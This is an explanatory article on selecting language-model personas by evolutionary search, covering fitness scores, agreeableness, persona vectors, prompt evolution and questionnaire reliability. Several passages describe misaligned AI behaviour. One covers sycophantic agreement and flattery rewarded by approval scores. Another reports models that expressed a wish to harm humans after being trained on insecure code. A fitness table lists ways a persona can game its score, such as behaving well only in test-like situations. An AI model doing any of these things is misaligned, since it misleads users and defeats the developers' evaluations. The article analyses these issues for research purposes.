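# Selecting language model personas by evolutionary search: fitness criteria, agreeableness and stability

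## Personas, traits and the evolutionary loop

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. A chat assistant is a language model that writes one side of a conversation. Its persona is the character it presents, including its manner, values and habits of response. A persona might be patient, cautious or quick to praise, for example. A developer can write a persona by hand or search for one as a breeder would, by making several versions, scoring each, keeping the best, varying them and repeating the process. Computer scientists call this evolutionary search, and they call the score that decides how many descendants a version leaves its fitness.

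Most of the problems come from the fitness score. Nobody can directly measure whether a persona serves people well, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they want. An obvious proxy is approval from users or hired raters. People often like an answer because it agrees with them, so a search that rewards approval can end with a persona that agrees with users when they are wrong.

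### Setting a persona

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) say in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and uses the term interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". In their experiments, a persona is a single disposition, such as being evil or humorous. It is clearer to call that a trait, meaning one measurable tendency, and to keep "persona" for the whole character. The distinction matters in a search because one new sentence in a persona's description may shift several traits together.

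The easiest way to set a persona is with a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation starts. The prompt can describe a character in words or list trait scores.

Training shapes a model's persona more deeply. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust its parameters so that its replies in dialogues come closer to what they want. The resulting default character of a deployed chat model is called the Assistant persona. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can then change that character again.

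A developer can also leave the prompt and the parameters alone and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and a second model scores the outputs so that they can discard the failures. They average the activations on each side and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

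The result is a direction in activation space, a "persona vector". Adding it while the model writes strengthens the trait:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,\mu\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, so $c$ is the strength of the push as a fraction of that size.

Prompting and steering can conflict. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors, and fine-tuning seemed more reliable for broad changes. The strength of prompt cues is one reason to run an evolutionary search over text, and another is that text is easy to copy and reword.

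### Agreeableness and sycophancy

Psychologists often describe human personality with five broad traits, the "Big Five". Openness is receptiveness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness is organisation and responsibility, extraversion is sociability and energy, and neuroticism is emotional instability and sensitivity to stress. Agreeableness is the tendency to trust, to cooperate and to avoid conflict.

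Agreeableness includes tendencies that can conflict, such as frankness and a readiness to give way. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* describes the wish to maintain harmony between people as the core of the trait, and divides the trait into compassion and politeness. One standard questionnaire measures six facets. *Interactions between donor Agreeableness and recipient characteristics in predicting charitable donation* groups trust, altruism and tender-mindedness under compassion, and straightforwardness, compliance and modesty under politeness and acquiescence.

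Language models score high on agreeableness. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models a 44-item questionnaire twenty times each. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 averaged 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 in a human sample. A questionnaire only records how a model answers statements about itself, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that the high scores may reflect a bias towards socially desirable answers.

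Their behavioural test is more informative. The models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Sakai and colleagues set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 in the prompt and held the other four fixed. Agreeableness affected cooperation more than any other trait in all three models. In a separate comparison, telling the models their own measured scores also made them more cooperative, but GPT-3.5-turbo's extra cooperation went to opponents that always betrayed or moved at random, against which cooperating lowers a player's own score.

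Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, which is different from warmth. If a user asks for comments on a business plan that counts the same revenue twice, a warm assistant can acknowledge the work, point out the double counting and offer to help fix it, while a sycophantic one just praises the plan. A persona can also be cold and sycophantic, for example by replying to a false claim with a curt "Correct". Human personality research offers some support for this distinction, since the six-factor HEXACO model has a separate dimension, honesty-humility, and people who score very low on it flatter others to get what they want. The two most likely overlap in compliance, the habit of giving way when someone pushes back. Whether a warmer persona also becomes more sycophantic is an empirical question that measuring warmth alone cannot answer.

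### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggest that a developer who changes a model's persona is changing a character the model simulates. To predict text well, a model has to predict what people and fictional characters will say and do, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters. Post-training then elicits one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They don't claim to have originated the idea, which several earlier writers had discussed.

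In its strictest version, the theory treats training as an update on evidence. Let $h$ be a hypothesis about what sort of character the Assistant is, and suppose that training rewards the answer $y$ to the question $x$. Then

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

Characters who would have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows that "selection" in the theory's name means post-training narrows down a range of characters the model has already learned. The formula has no step that copies a character, alters the copy and lets the two compete, so it does not describe breeding a population. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, places the refinements made in post-training "roughly within the space of existing personas".

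Some of the best evidence comes from training on one task that changes a model's behaviour on others. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm humans. The theory explains this by noting that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes malicious characters more likely. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad change does not appear, as the theory predicts. Because the code is the same in both cases, the change is hard to explain as a direct effect of the code.

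Marks and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. This evidence is weaker, because a model that merely reused common phrases might write the same thing.

The direction in activation space that marks out the Assistant exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Emotional conversations can push a model away from that region, which is one form of persona drift. Outside work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL also suggests that persona directions form before post-training. They extracted persona vectors from successive stages of one model's pretraining and found usable ones after 0.22 per cent of it. Those early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the final direction was only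 about 0.3 (1 would be identical). The work covers four traits in models of seven and eight billion parameters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. A simple classifier could read emotional content equally well from the activations of a model without post-training and from those of its post-trained versions.

A model can possess a character without behaving like it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested pretraining designed to instil chosen values in a persona. At the end of pretraining, the model trained this way scored 52.1 per cent on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference emerged only after post-training, as one would expect from a theory of elicitation.

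Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona accounts for. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. They also describe a middle case that matters for any attempt to score personas. A model trained to hold users' attention might keep a stock of personas and switch between them whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no single persona did.

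In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. They then let the model complete the user's sentence. In one example, it continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and with the other side 1 per cent. The version without post-training typically split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the model was writing as the user. Several of the rival views are compatible with this result, but it counts against treating the trained model as a pure predictor of text. The forum post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more critical, calling persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future.

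A fitness test measures behaviour, whether it comes from the persona or from something else. Someone searching over personas can therefore infer that a persona that was honest on the test will be honest elsewhere only if the persona mostly determines the model's behaviour.

### The evolutionary loop

Suzuki and Arita (2023) ran about the simplest complete version of the loop with players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*.

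1. They begin with a population of thirty players. Each carries one sentence describing a personality, taken from a set of seven that ChatGPT had written.
2. They score each player. A small language model reads the sentence and chooses a move for each of the sixteen possible histories of the last two rounds. Every player then meets every other for twenty rounds, and its average payoff is its fitness.
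3. They select parents at random in proportion to fitness. Player $i$ becomes the parent of any given child with probability $f_i / \sum_j f_j$, so a player with twice the payoff leaves, on average, twice the offspring.
4. They introduce variation. Each child inherits its parent's sentence, but with a probability of 5 per cent the language model rewords it slightly towards cooperation or selfishness. One such request turned "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals" into "Collaborative spirit with occasional self-interest peeking through."
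5. They repeat this for 1,000 generations.

Evolution of this kind requires variation among candidates, inheritance that makes offspring resemble their parents, and unequal reproduction, in which some candidates leave more offspring because of how they differ. If Suzuki and Arita had switched off the rewording, the population could only have reshuffled its seven initial sentences. If children had received random sentences, a parent's success would not have influenced the next generation's personas. If every player had left the same number of offspring, the payoffs would have had no effect.

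None of the conditions requires quality, so a population moves towards whatever the score rewards, and it may not settle there. In one of the ten runs, the share of cooperative moves fell to about 0.2, climbed past 0.7, collapsed to about 0.1 and rose again. Payoff in a game depends on who else is playing, so a selfish newcomer can do well in a generous population. This kind of reversal doesn't arise for an assistant that answers a fixed set of questions.

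The steps can be done in other ways. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) evolve the system prompt of a working support assistant, including its tone, its use of tools and the structure of its replies. They keep the highest-scoring prompts unchanged, combine pairs of them into new prompts and then mutate the new ones. A prompt that breaks a business rule gets zero fitness or is excluded from the start. After two generations, average accuracy at routing users' requests had risen from 62.6 to 68.0 per cent. It reached only 64.0 per cent without mutation and 63.3 per cent without combining prompts. But the test had thirty cases, so the best prompt's gain from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent amounts to two more correct answers.

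Their procedure also returns the prompt that scored highest on the data that guided the search, so its score tends to overstate how good it is. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) guards against this by splitting its tasks into three sets: one for generating candidates, one for choosing among them, and a held-out test set used only for the final evaluation.

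### Different kinds of selection, different things that evolve

Deliberate search of this sort meets all three conditions by design. People also speak of selecting a persona when developers train a model on ratings, reinforcing the replies that raters prefer. This training changes one model step by step, without a population of competing descendants, so it is not evolution in the strict sense. It can still favour agreement in much the same way, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew for being too flattering.

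Selection can also happen without anyone planning it. Users stay with some assistants and leave others, and companies notice. There is also a loose form of inheritance. Marks and colleagues observe that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones, because it enters the text that later models train on.

Studies also differ in what they evolve. Wang and colleagues evolve a deployed assistant, so their work is the most relevant to users. In a two-week live trial, the share of questions that users resolved without human help rose by 9.0 percentage points. But the new system combined the evolved prompt with a new way of retrieving documents and a new evaluation process, so the trial does not show how much the evolution contributed. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) evolves a whole task prompt in which the persona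 is only one slot, and the search may leave that slot empty.

Other searches evolve simulated users, which are language models told to play the human side of a conversation. *Persona Generators* (2026) evolves code that writes whole populations of personas, with their diversity as the fitness score. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also evolves a program that writes user personas, to test assistants against more realistic users. A rude or confused persona may be a success in this work because its purpose is to show how an assistant handles such users, though the same persona would be a failure in an assistant.

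In Suzuki and Arita's game, players choose between two moves. The game can show when cooperative personalities spread, but it cannot measure sycophancy because players never tell anyone whether a statement is true.

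## Writing a persona in a form that can be varied and inherited

An evolutionary search needs something it can copy. Biologists distinguish the genotype, the stored description that parents pass on, from the phenotype, the body and behaviour it produces. A persona's genotype might be a paragraph in a system prompt, and its phenotype is how the model then behaves. The search selects personas by their behaviour but copies and mutates their stored descriptions. The choice of genotype therefore affects which changes are easy to make and how much anyone can learn by examining the winning persona.

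| Genotype | A mutation | Cost of testing one candidate | What the winner reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence describing the character | A language model rewords it | A few model calls in a simple game, whole conversations for an assistant | Anyone can read it, but words and behaviour may disagree |
| A list of prompt components | Adding, deleting, reordering or rewording a component | A run through a set of test questions | Which kinds of component survive |
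| A program that writes personas | An edit to the code or to the prompts inside it | Conversations with every persona it writes | The rules for making personas |
| Weights or activations | A small random change to some numbers | The same conversations, plus access to the model's internals | Very little without further experiments |

Of these forms, programs take the most work to test. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, for example, each candidate program has to write several personas before it can be scored. A developer could also evolve numbers, perhaps by treating the strength of each persona vector as a gene and adding random noise to it. Such a search might find characters that are hard to describe in words, but its winner would be a list of numbers specific to one model. Most researchers have stayed with text. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated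 Optimization* (2026) notes that most work combining language models with evolution still searches over prompts, code or candidate programs.

### A sentence as a gene

Suzuki and Arita's Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to trace from gene to behaviour. Two players who cooperate earn 4 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns 0. Meta's Llama-2-13b reads the gene, a sentence describing a personality, and chooses a move for each of the $2^4 = 16$ possible two-round histories. The phenotype is the resulting string of Cs (cooperate) and Ds (defect). "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely" produced fifteen Ds and one C, while "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success" produced ten Cs and six Ds.

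The program puts the sixteen questions to Llama once for each new sentence, then stores and reuses the answers. With thirty children per generation and a 5 per cent mutation rate, about 1.5 new sentences appear in each generation. A run of 1,000 generations therefore needs roughly 1,500 rewordings and 24,000 answers from the model, not counting retries. An assistant would need far more testing because nobody can list every situation it might meet.

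The stored answers are partly random. When Suzuki and Arita generated fifty strings from each of their seven starting sentences, the most selfish and the most cooperative sentences gave fairly steady cooperation rates of about 0.1 and 0.7, but the sentences in between varied more. During evolution, each sentence keeps the first string Llama produces for it, so a sentence can spread because that string happened to be a good one.

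This model chooses parents in proportion to payoff. The method is called roulette-wheel selection because each player in effect has a slice of a wheel, sized by its payoff, and a separate spin picks the parent of each child. If the average payoff is $\bar f$, a player with payoff $f_i$ has $f_i / \bar f$ offspring on average.

Suppose the average payoff is 2.4 and one player earns 3.6. The thirty payoffs add up to 72, so this player's slice is 5 per cent of the wheel, and thirty spins give it 1.5 children on average. Even so, the chance that all thirty spins miss the player and it has no children is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21 per cent.

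The method is also sensitive to the scale of the score. If users rate personas from 1 to 5 and the average is 4.2, a persona rated 4.4 will have only 1.05 offspring on average, which is barely an advantage. Selecting by rank avoids this problem. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) ranked seven players by score, made two copies of each of the top two, kept the middle three and dropped the bottom two.

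### Swings between cooperation and selfishness

In their 2023 preprint, Suzuki and Arita chose to plot a trial in which the swings in cooperation were clearly visible. The dates they give are unreliable, because they put the peak of cooperation at about generation 650 but the later collapse at about generation 600.

The journal version, from March 2024, has fifteen trials and follows one of them more closely. Cooperation fell to about 5 per cent of moves and stayed there until about generation 300. It then jumped to about 55 per cent as "Prioritizes collective achievements, personal growth ensues" took over, fluctuated, and reached about 75 per cent around generation 850. By generation 900 it had dropped to 15 per cent, after a sentence about personal success "at all costs" had invaded. Suzuki and Arita describe this invader as almost always defecting, but the string of moves they print for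 it includes six cooperative moves and is identical to the string for an earlier, milder sentence, so the paper probably contains an error here.

Across all fifteen trials, cooperation averaged 0.31 and its most common value was about 0.18. Populations were mostly selfish, with occasional cooperative spells.

In a control experiment, Suzuki and Arita left out the sentences and evolved the strings of sixteen moves directly, with mutations that flipped one or two moves at random. Cooperation averaged 0.50. This comparison does not establish that personality sentences make a population more selfish, because the difference could have other causes. Random flipping by itself pulls a string towards half Cs and half Ds. When the sentences were used, Llama had instructions to maximise its own money regardless of the other player's, whatever its personality, and even the most cooperative starting sentence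 produced cooperation in only about 70 per cent of cases.

Because the genes are in English, researchers can check which words are associated with success. In the preprint's table, "thrill-seeker" has the highest rate of successful defection, 0.714, meaning that players with this word in their sentence defected against a cooperating opponent in about 71 per cent of rounds. The caption gives 94.7 per cent for it, but the running text agrees with the table. For the journal version, Suzuki and Arita counted only words that had appeared in at least 500 individuals, and "thrill-seeker" is no longer listed. "Skepticism" now has the highest rate, 0.261.

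"Caring" ranks third, at 0.253. It came from sentences such as "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings", and players with these personas did well by exploiting cooperators. Someone who read the winning personas without watching them play could easily have misjudged them.

The mutations in this experiment also differ from random copying errors, because every rewording leans towards either cooperation or selfishness. The direction is random and doesn't depend on payoffs, so selection still determines which personas spread, but the experimenters chose in advance how most of the variation would occur. Selection could hardly favour patience or curiosity unless a rewording happened to introduce one of them. The same choice could seriously distort a search for an assistant persona. If the mutation prompt offered only "warmer" and "cooler", the search would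 mostly explore warmth, whatever the fitness score measured.

Horiguchi and colleagues tried writing personas as numbers and as sentences, and found the numbers easier to follow. In their game, players can cheat on a test and punish one another. In one version, each player's genes were two numbers from 1 to 7, for vengefulness and boldness, and a mutation replaced one of them with a random value. The population gathered around the middle of both scales, and this was easy to plot. In the other version, the genes were personality descriptions of about ten words, and GPT-4 mutated them by rewording them. Five trials of forty generations ended quite differently, with widespread cheating in one and almost none in two others. Horiguchi and colleagues found these results harder to interpret, and attribute the differences partly to the starting personalities. With only seven players, chance must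 also have played a large part.

### Evolving the behaviour and describing it afterwards

Yildirim (2025), in *Evolving Personalities in Chaos*, reversed the order. The genotype is a string of eighteen bits, two for the opening moves and one for each of the sixteen possible two-round histories. In crossover, a child takes each bit from either parent with equal probability. Mutation then flips each bit with a probability of 2 per cent, so about 70 per cent of children carry no mutation. Fifty players evolve for 100 generations while random events reverse their moves, halve their payoffs or wipe their memories.

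Yildirim uses language only at the end. He puts a champion through four tests, including fifty rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. He then gives the results to GPT-5.1, which writes a name, a motto and a short description. GPT-5.1 named one champion "The Paranoid Pacifist". That champion cooperates in four of its eighteen entries and betrayed the opponent that always cooperates in 25 of the 50 rounds.

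The profile is easier to understand than a row of bits, but descendants don't inherit it and it didn't affect who won. Yildirim judged only qualitatively whether the names fitted, and calling a player that mostly defects pacifist seems questionable. A stricter check would be to give the description to another model, have it play the game and count how many of the eighteen moves it reproduces. Suzuki and Arita's sentences pass a version of this test automatically, because the sentences themselves produce the moves.

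Some researchers also use "evolution" to describe adaptation within a single agent, without a population, reproduction or selection. In *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) store a persona as eight weights that add up to one. The agent raises a weight temporarily when a situation calls for it and later reflects on whether to keep the change.

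### What a language model adds when it rewrites

A language model that rewords a sentence brings its own tendencies to the change, whereas flipping a random bit favours neither cooperation nor defection. These tendencies are clearest when there is no selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model repeatedly mutate small programs that steered an agent around a grid. Each chain ran for 300 mutations and kept every valid result. In 87 per cent of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than twenty distinct program structures, and most of the remaining variation came from swapping details such as left and right. Classical random mutation of the same starting programs averaged about 143 structures.

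The wording of the request had a large and unpredictable effect. Gurkan and colleagues found that the model averaged 1.7 structures over thirty chains when asked for "a small mutation", and 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". Models also differed, and those with reasoning switched on explored more widely, but this comparison used only one chain for each model and prompt.

Ordinary prose shows similar patterns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing settles into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembles the one two steps earlier. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), information became more distorted as texts passed along chains of translations. Tighter prompts and control of the temperature, which sets how random a model's output is, reduced the distortion. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) looked for biases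 that a single rewrite would not reveal. According to a summary by Gurkan and colleagues, the toxicity, positivity and difficulty of the texts converged on typical values over successive rewrites.

Most of the evidence on personas comes from studies of models writing them rather than rewriting them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions became more positive and more subjective as a model supplied more of the detail. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was absent. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models create personas from answers to personality questionnaires. The personas from all five skewed towards young, educated, white, Western people with centrist or progressive views.

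Both studies concern simulated people, so they don't show what happens to an assistant's persona. But together with the results on chains, they make it plausible that a persona would become more positive over hundreds of rewordings even if nobody selected for that.

This makes it harder to interpret any search that uses approval as its score. If the winning persona is more agreeable than its ancestor, the cause may be the ratings or the model that did the rewording. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running chains without selection to find prompts that keep exploring, and the same procedure could serve as a control. A developer would reword the starting persona for the same number of generations, keep every version and measure agreeableness at the end. If the selected persona were more agreeable than the unselected ones, that would be better evidence that the ratings had an effect.

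### Breeding prompts from components

A developer can limit the influence of rewording by assembling prompts from ready-made parts. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024) collected 300 system prompts from earlier work and sorted them into nine categories, including roles, styles, emotions and instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4o then expanded the collection to 9,000 components, most a single sentence long. Each candidate in the search is an ordered list of these components.

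A mutation adds a component that GPT-4o suggests, rephrases one, deletes one, swaps the order of two, or merges two into one. Crossover takes a random subset of two parents' components. This is easy with lists, but two sentences have no obvious places to split, so a language model has to blend them.

Fitness is the average score on 42 sets of test questions, covering areas such as mathematics, common sense and social understanding. Testing thousands of prompts on all 42 sets would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to predict which prompts would score well. On new prompts, its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They call it a reward model, which often means a model that predicts human ratings, but this one predicts only test scores.

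In each of its 25 rounds, the search discarded the half of the prompts with the worst predicted scores. It then refilled the population by mutating prompts from the top tenth or crossing them with prompts from the top half. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 of the resulting prompts through the real tests and used the scores to retrain the predictor.

The winning prompts improved scores by about 10 per cent over an empty system prompt on three mid-sized open models. They also clearly beat the stock instruction "Let's think step by step". Role descriptions such as "you are an AI assistant" survived far less often than expected by chance. Instructions about reasoning and behaviour settled at around two or three per prompt, and the winners usually kept about one component that gave the assistant a good quality.

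This result suggests that a search that selects personas only for accuracy may discard much of their character. It doesn't show that roles are useless in conversation, because a role label is only a small part of a persona and test questions mostly reward correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted one model's activations on 420 questions. The evolved system prompt moved them into a new region, while prompts that another method had tuned for individual tasks shifted them only slightly. The plot shows just two dimensions out of thousands, but it suggests that a search over text can substantially change a model's internal state without editing that state directly.

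### Which models make good mutators

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen language models at writing mutations. They ran the same evolutionary loop with each model on eight tasks, two of which were to improve a prompt. Each run had thirty generations of ten offspring. All 240 runs cost about $500, or roughly $2 each, though scoring a summary automatically is much cheaper than holding conversations with a persona.

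Models that were good at a task without evolution tended to finish with better results, but models with similar starting ability often got very different results. Producing more novel candidates didn't help on average. The best predictor of the final result was how often a run improved on its best score so far. Successful models tended to make small changes, staying close to candidates that already scored well.

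This is compatible with the worry that language models produce too little variation, because a good refiner's small changes are both new and better, whereas a model that alternates between two old versions never improves on either. The main finding is partly arithmetic, since a run that improves more often will usually finish with a higher score. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues let a weaker refiner write some of the offspring. Results fell sharply in route planning and in packing items into bins, and less consistently in prompt improvement.

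*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* evolves simulated users that make assistants fail. Its mutating model reads transcripts of a persona's conversations before rewriting it, so the results of testing shape the next change. This makes the variation directed in a stronger sense than in Suzuki and Arita's game. Filters then reject rewrites that are unclear, tied to one particular task or too similar to earlier attempts. On a set of telecom support tasks, the selected persona lowered the assistant's score by 25.3 percentage points. Without the check on the persona text, the search found a persona that lowered it by only 4.3 points.

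### The same text in another model

A persona written as text can easily be copied to another model, but it may not produce the same behaviour there. In the same telecom experiment, the researchers gave two other models the persona that had evolved with GPT-5.4 playing the user, and kept the assistant under test the same. The persona had lowered the assistant's score by 25.3 points with GPT-5.4, but lowered it by less than 5 with the other models. On delivery tasks, the drop shrank from 25.0 points to 12.5 with one model and 5.8 with the other.

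SPRIG's prompts had a similar problem. They kept only part of their advantage on other models of about the same size, and gave no statistically significant gain on larger models from the same families. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the prompts generalise effectively across model families and sizes. The prompts did carry over well to other languages. Sakai and colleagues also found that the effect of personality descriptions changed between generations of models, with later models cooperating more selectively.

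A persona's behaviour therefore depends on the underlying model as well as the persona's text. If a company evolves a system prompt for one version of an assistant and then updates the model, it needs to test the persona again, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

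## Choosing what counts as fitness for a single persona

The table lists eight scores that could serve as a persona's fitness. The shortcuts in its last column can arise without anyone intending them, because selection will keep a random rewording that raises the score by a shortcut.

| Criterion | What it measures | Cheapest way to score well without the wanted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | How the model rates statements about itself | Give the socially desirable answer to every statement |
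| Observed behaviour | What the persona does in test conversations | Behave well only in situations that resemble the test |
| Task accuracy | The share of answers that match a key | Fit the quirks of the particular questions |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers | State the same average confidence every time |
| Payoff in a game | Points won against particular opponents | Exploit generous opponents |
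| Human approval | Whether users or raters like the answer | Agree with them and praise them |
| A judge model's rating | Whether another language model likes the answer | Write longer answers with more headings and lists |
| Consistency | Whether the persona answers alike on repetition | Repeat a stock answer, right or wrong |

A persona can meet the definition of calibration through a shortcut. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and always claims to be 70 per cent sure, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to check. The Brier score can distinguish this persona from a more informative one. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The first persona scores 0.21. Another persona with the same accuracy might claim to be 95 per cent sure on 60 questions and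 get 57 right, then claim to be 32.5 per cent sure on the other 40 and get 13 right. It is equally well calibrated but scores about 0.12.

Observed behaviour is usually closest to what a developer wants, but measuring it means staging conversations and scoring them. Questionnaires take almost no effort, so it is tempting to use them instead.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, that a person or model rates, typically from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, and nine of them measure agreeableness. Five of the nine describe an agreeable person ("Likes to cooperate with others"). The other four describe a disagreeable one ("Starts quarrels with others"), so the scorer reverses them by replacing a rating $r$ with $6 - r$. The agreeableness score is the average of the nine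 ratings after this reversal.

Reversed items keep a model from scoring high on agreeableness just by agreeing with every statement. A model that answers 5 to all nine items gets five 5s and four 1s after reverse scoring, which average 3.2. Reversed items don't correct for a model that always picks the nicer answer, since it will agree that it cooperates, deny that it quarrels and score a perfect 5. Sakai and colleagues suspected that a bias of this kind was behind the high agreeableness scores of OpenAI's models.

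Researchers collect the ratings in different ways. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari et al., 2023) put each item in a separate prompt, so that earlier items could not affect later ones, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the five possible answers. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling et al., 2025) asked for a single digit with no explanation and, in most of its tests, put the items one after another in the same conversation.

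Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit a chatbot. The agreeableness item "Is generally trusting" became "Tends to accept premises without question". If the scoring key stays the same, agreeing with the new item raises a model's agreeableness score, even though the habit it describes would make the model a worse assistant. A developer who selected on that questionnaire would reward something close to sycophancy even before collecting any user ratings.

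### Reliability and instability

Serapio-García and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires, one of 300 items and the 44-item inventory, to eighteen models. They surrounded the items with 1,250 combinations of fifty short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five instructions and five ways of presenting the scale. They then asked whether the items for one trait agreed with each other, using measures such as Cronbach's alpha:

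$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across the 1,250 combinations, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the items' total. Alpha approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together.

Post-training made a large difference. One 62-billion-parameter Google model had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 before instruction tuning, and its instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires also correlated in the tuned models, at 0.90 in GPT-4o, compared with about zero in the untuned Llama 2 models.

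A good questionnaire should also distinguish between traits. Serapio-García and colleagues required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with a difference of 0.48, while GPT-4o mini (0.38) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.28) failed. If a model fails this test, a search for high agreeableness scores may select for a generally favourable self-description instead of agreeableness.

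Tosato and colleagues used a set of tests they call PERSIST to check whether a model gives the same answer to the same item each time. They tested 25 open models, mostly at temperature 0, the least random setting, and put the items in 250 different orders. Larger models were more consistent, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Paraphrasing the items increased the variation further in models above 50 billion parameters. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that models' scores changed far more on retesting than human scores do.

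Several obvious ways to make the answers more stable worked badly. Step-by-step reasoning generally made the answers more variable, although the models assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made the large models' answers more stable but the small models' answers much less stable. The chatbot version of the questionnaire produced about as much instability as the original, so odd questions about human feelings cannot fully explain the problem.

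These results are compatible with the high alphas. Alpha rises when responses to the items move together across prompts, as they would if a biography about animal shelters made a model endorse every agreeable item more strongly. A high alpha therefore shows that the items measure something in common, but the score can still change with the prompt.

How much these errors harm a search depends on whether they cancel. If each item's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors are independent, the average of nine items has a standard deviation of 0.1. If all nine items shift together, it stays at 0.3. In that case, if one persona is truly 0.2 points more agreeable than another and each takes the test once, the less agreeable persona gets the higher score about 32 per cent of the time. Averaging over twenty shuffled versions of the test cuts that to about 2 per cent, so repetition can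 fix much of this problem with little computation.

Selecting for consistency itself would be a mistake. In PERSIST, a Buddhist monk persona answered more consistently than the ordinary assistant, but that is not a reason to deploy it. Tosato and colleagues also point out that large models may look steady because their scores are near the end of the scale and have little room to vary.

### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

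A model's agreeableness score could be stable and still be a poor guide to its behavior. Serapio-García and colleagues, for example, checked agreeableness against measures of aggression, but those measures were also questionnaires. A model that has learned which descriptions go together in human writing could pass this check without behaving accordingly. They also found that personality prompts changed the social media posts that models wrote. This is better evidence, but it concerns the effect of a prompt on style.

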